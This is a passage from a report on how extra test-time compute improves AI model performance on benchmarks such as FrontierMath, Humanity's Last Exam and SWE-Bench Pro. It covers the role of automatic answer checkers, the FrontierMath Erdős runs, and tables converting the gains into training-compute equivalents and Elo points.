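| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
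| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget barely increased. All six models were still improving there at 10 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench barely rose with 625 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and results varied widely between models.

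Even without feedback, a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. The curves therefore include some of the benefit of repeated guessing, and they can't fall when a model abandons a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues found lower scores on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why such curves tend to rise smoothly. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so each increase in the budget lets the agent finish some longer tasks. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Performance on a single task may jump suddenly while the average over many tasks rises steadily.

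Newer models also gain more from a large inference budget. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this mostly to solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less to using fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. If an older model can't solve a problem at any budget, more inference can't replace the newer model's training. But the generations differ in training methods as well as training compute, so the results don't show how much inference compute could replace a given amount of training compute.

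### Tasks that are hard to check

Humanity's Last Exam gives the most direct evidence that checking matters, because the questions stayed the same and only the feedback changed. Models gained 15.5 points from the larger budget when they learned whether their answers were correct, and 8.3 when they didn't. On FrontierMath, the gains were almost the same with and without feedback. One likely reason is that the models could run code to test their results on FrontierMath but had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam.

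The gains from sampling many answers also depend on whether correct answers can be checked automatically. METR cites a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising over four orders of magnitude of samples. Without an automatic checker, when a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer, extra samples stopped helping after several hundred. In a 2026 lecture, Noam Brown gives a lower limit for majority voting, under 100 samples. Voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, which doubles the odds of a correct answer and equals a gain of 120 Elo points, but more votes added almost nothing.

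AlphaCode could benefit from many more attempts when it had a program to test its answers. According to METR, it solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts each and over 30% with a million. That is a gain of about 150 Elo points for a thousandfold increase in attempts, or 50 per tenfold increase. A reliable checker therefore extends the range over which more compute helps, without making the gain from each tenfold increase large.

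Longer reasoning may even slightly reduce quality on tasks where quality is a matter of judgment. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) trained translation models with reinforcement learning and tested them on about 18,100 pairs of sentences. Letting the models reason before translating took more computation but lowered their scores by slightly over one percentage point on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. COMET may miss some improvements, but longer reasoning also brings almost no benefit on HealthBench, which uses grading criteria designed by doctors.

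A checker alone does not ensure large gains from longer reasoning. SWE-Bench Pro runs tests on each solution, yet models' scores hardly rose between 16 and 30 million tokens. The benchmark's usual token budget was already large, and the remaining problems may have required knowledge the models lacked.

### Open problems at a fixed price

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from September 2026, combines a perfect checker with very hard problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also uses, within 72 hours of working time and $300 of computation.

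In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, at costs of $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

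The solutions to the three additional problems each cost more than $300 and at most $1,384, so the original budget was too small for them. Two of the three problems were solved in only one of three attempts. The other 63 were still unsolved after 172 attempts. Most of the extra spending therefore produced no proofs, even though Lean would have verified a correct one immediately.

Converted to Elo, the increase from two successes to five is a gain of about 170 points for eleven times the cost, but with so few successes this is little more than an illustration. Epoch AI doesn't count the extra attempts as a benchmark score, because the setup and the number of attempts varied.

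These runs don't show the limit of what AI systems can solve. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or AI systems as of 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Writing a proof in Lean can also be much harder than finding it. An 18-page proof of another Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

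### Curves instead of single scores

In the 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that a single benchmark score hides how a model's ability depends on compute, and proposes publishing a curve of performance against compute. METR agrees that a score at one budget is adequate only if the curve flattens early. Brown adds that safety tests typically spend less than $100 on inference, while a government could spend $10 million. He also expects that an ability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so expensive tests would give early warning.

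The token budget can greatly change an estimate of a model's ability. AISI estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Curves for games and language models are still hard to compare. An exchange rate is a ratio, so it can be similar in two fields even if test-time compute and training both add much less in one of them. The table therefore gives the exchange rate and the Elo gain separately. The ranges for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam assume that models start with between 10% and 45% of answers correct. Problems vary in difficulty, which probably makes all the converted gains too low. The table omits Brown's poker figure because it doesn't compare two amounts of compute.

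| Player or test | Range of test-time compute | Training replaced by ten times the test-time compute | Elo points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1 to 512 nodes | 7-fold (4-fold for weak agents, about 30-fold for strong ones) | about 425 |
| Go, KataGo | 8 to 512 playouts | not measured | about 800 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | no search to at least 10,000 simulations | not measured | about 500 |
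| Chess, program trained on a limited budget | no search to 100,000 simulations | not measured | about 320 |
| Chess, MAV with external search | 100 to 2,000 simulations | not measured | about 210 |
| Olympiad proofs, AlphaProof | 2 minutes to 12 hours | not measured | about 30 |
| Programming, AlphaCode, every answer tested | 1,000 to 1 million attempts for the Elo figure | about 3-fold, partly extrapolated | about 50 |
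| Programming, AlphaCode, ten answers submitted | up to 1.45 orders of magnitude | about 5-fold | not measured |
| GPQA Diamond, various models | 111,300 to 1.6 million tokens | 7-fold by tokens, perhaps 30-fold by compute | not measured |
| FrontierMath, six models | 1 to 10 million tokens | not measured | about 80 to 160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, six models | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | not measured | about 45 to 85 |
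| Language models in general, Ord's range | not specified | 3- to 10-fold | not measured |
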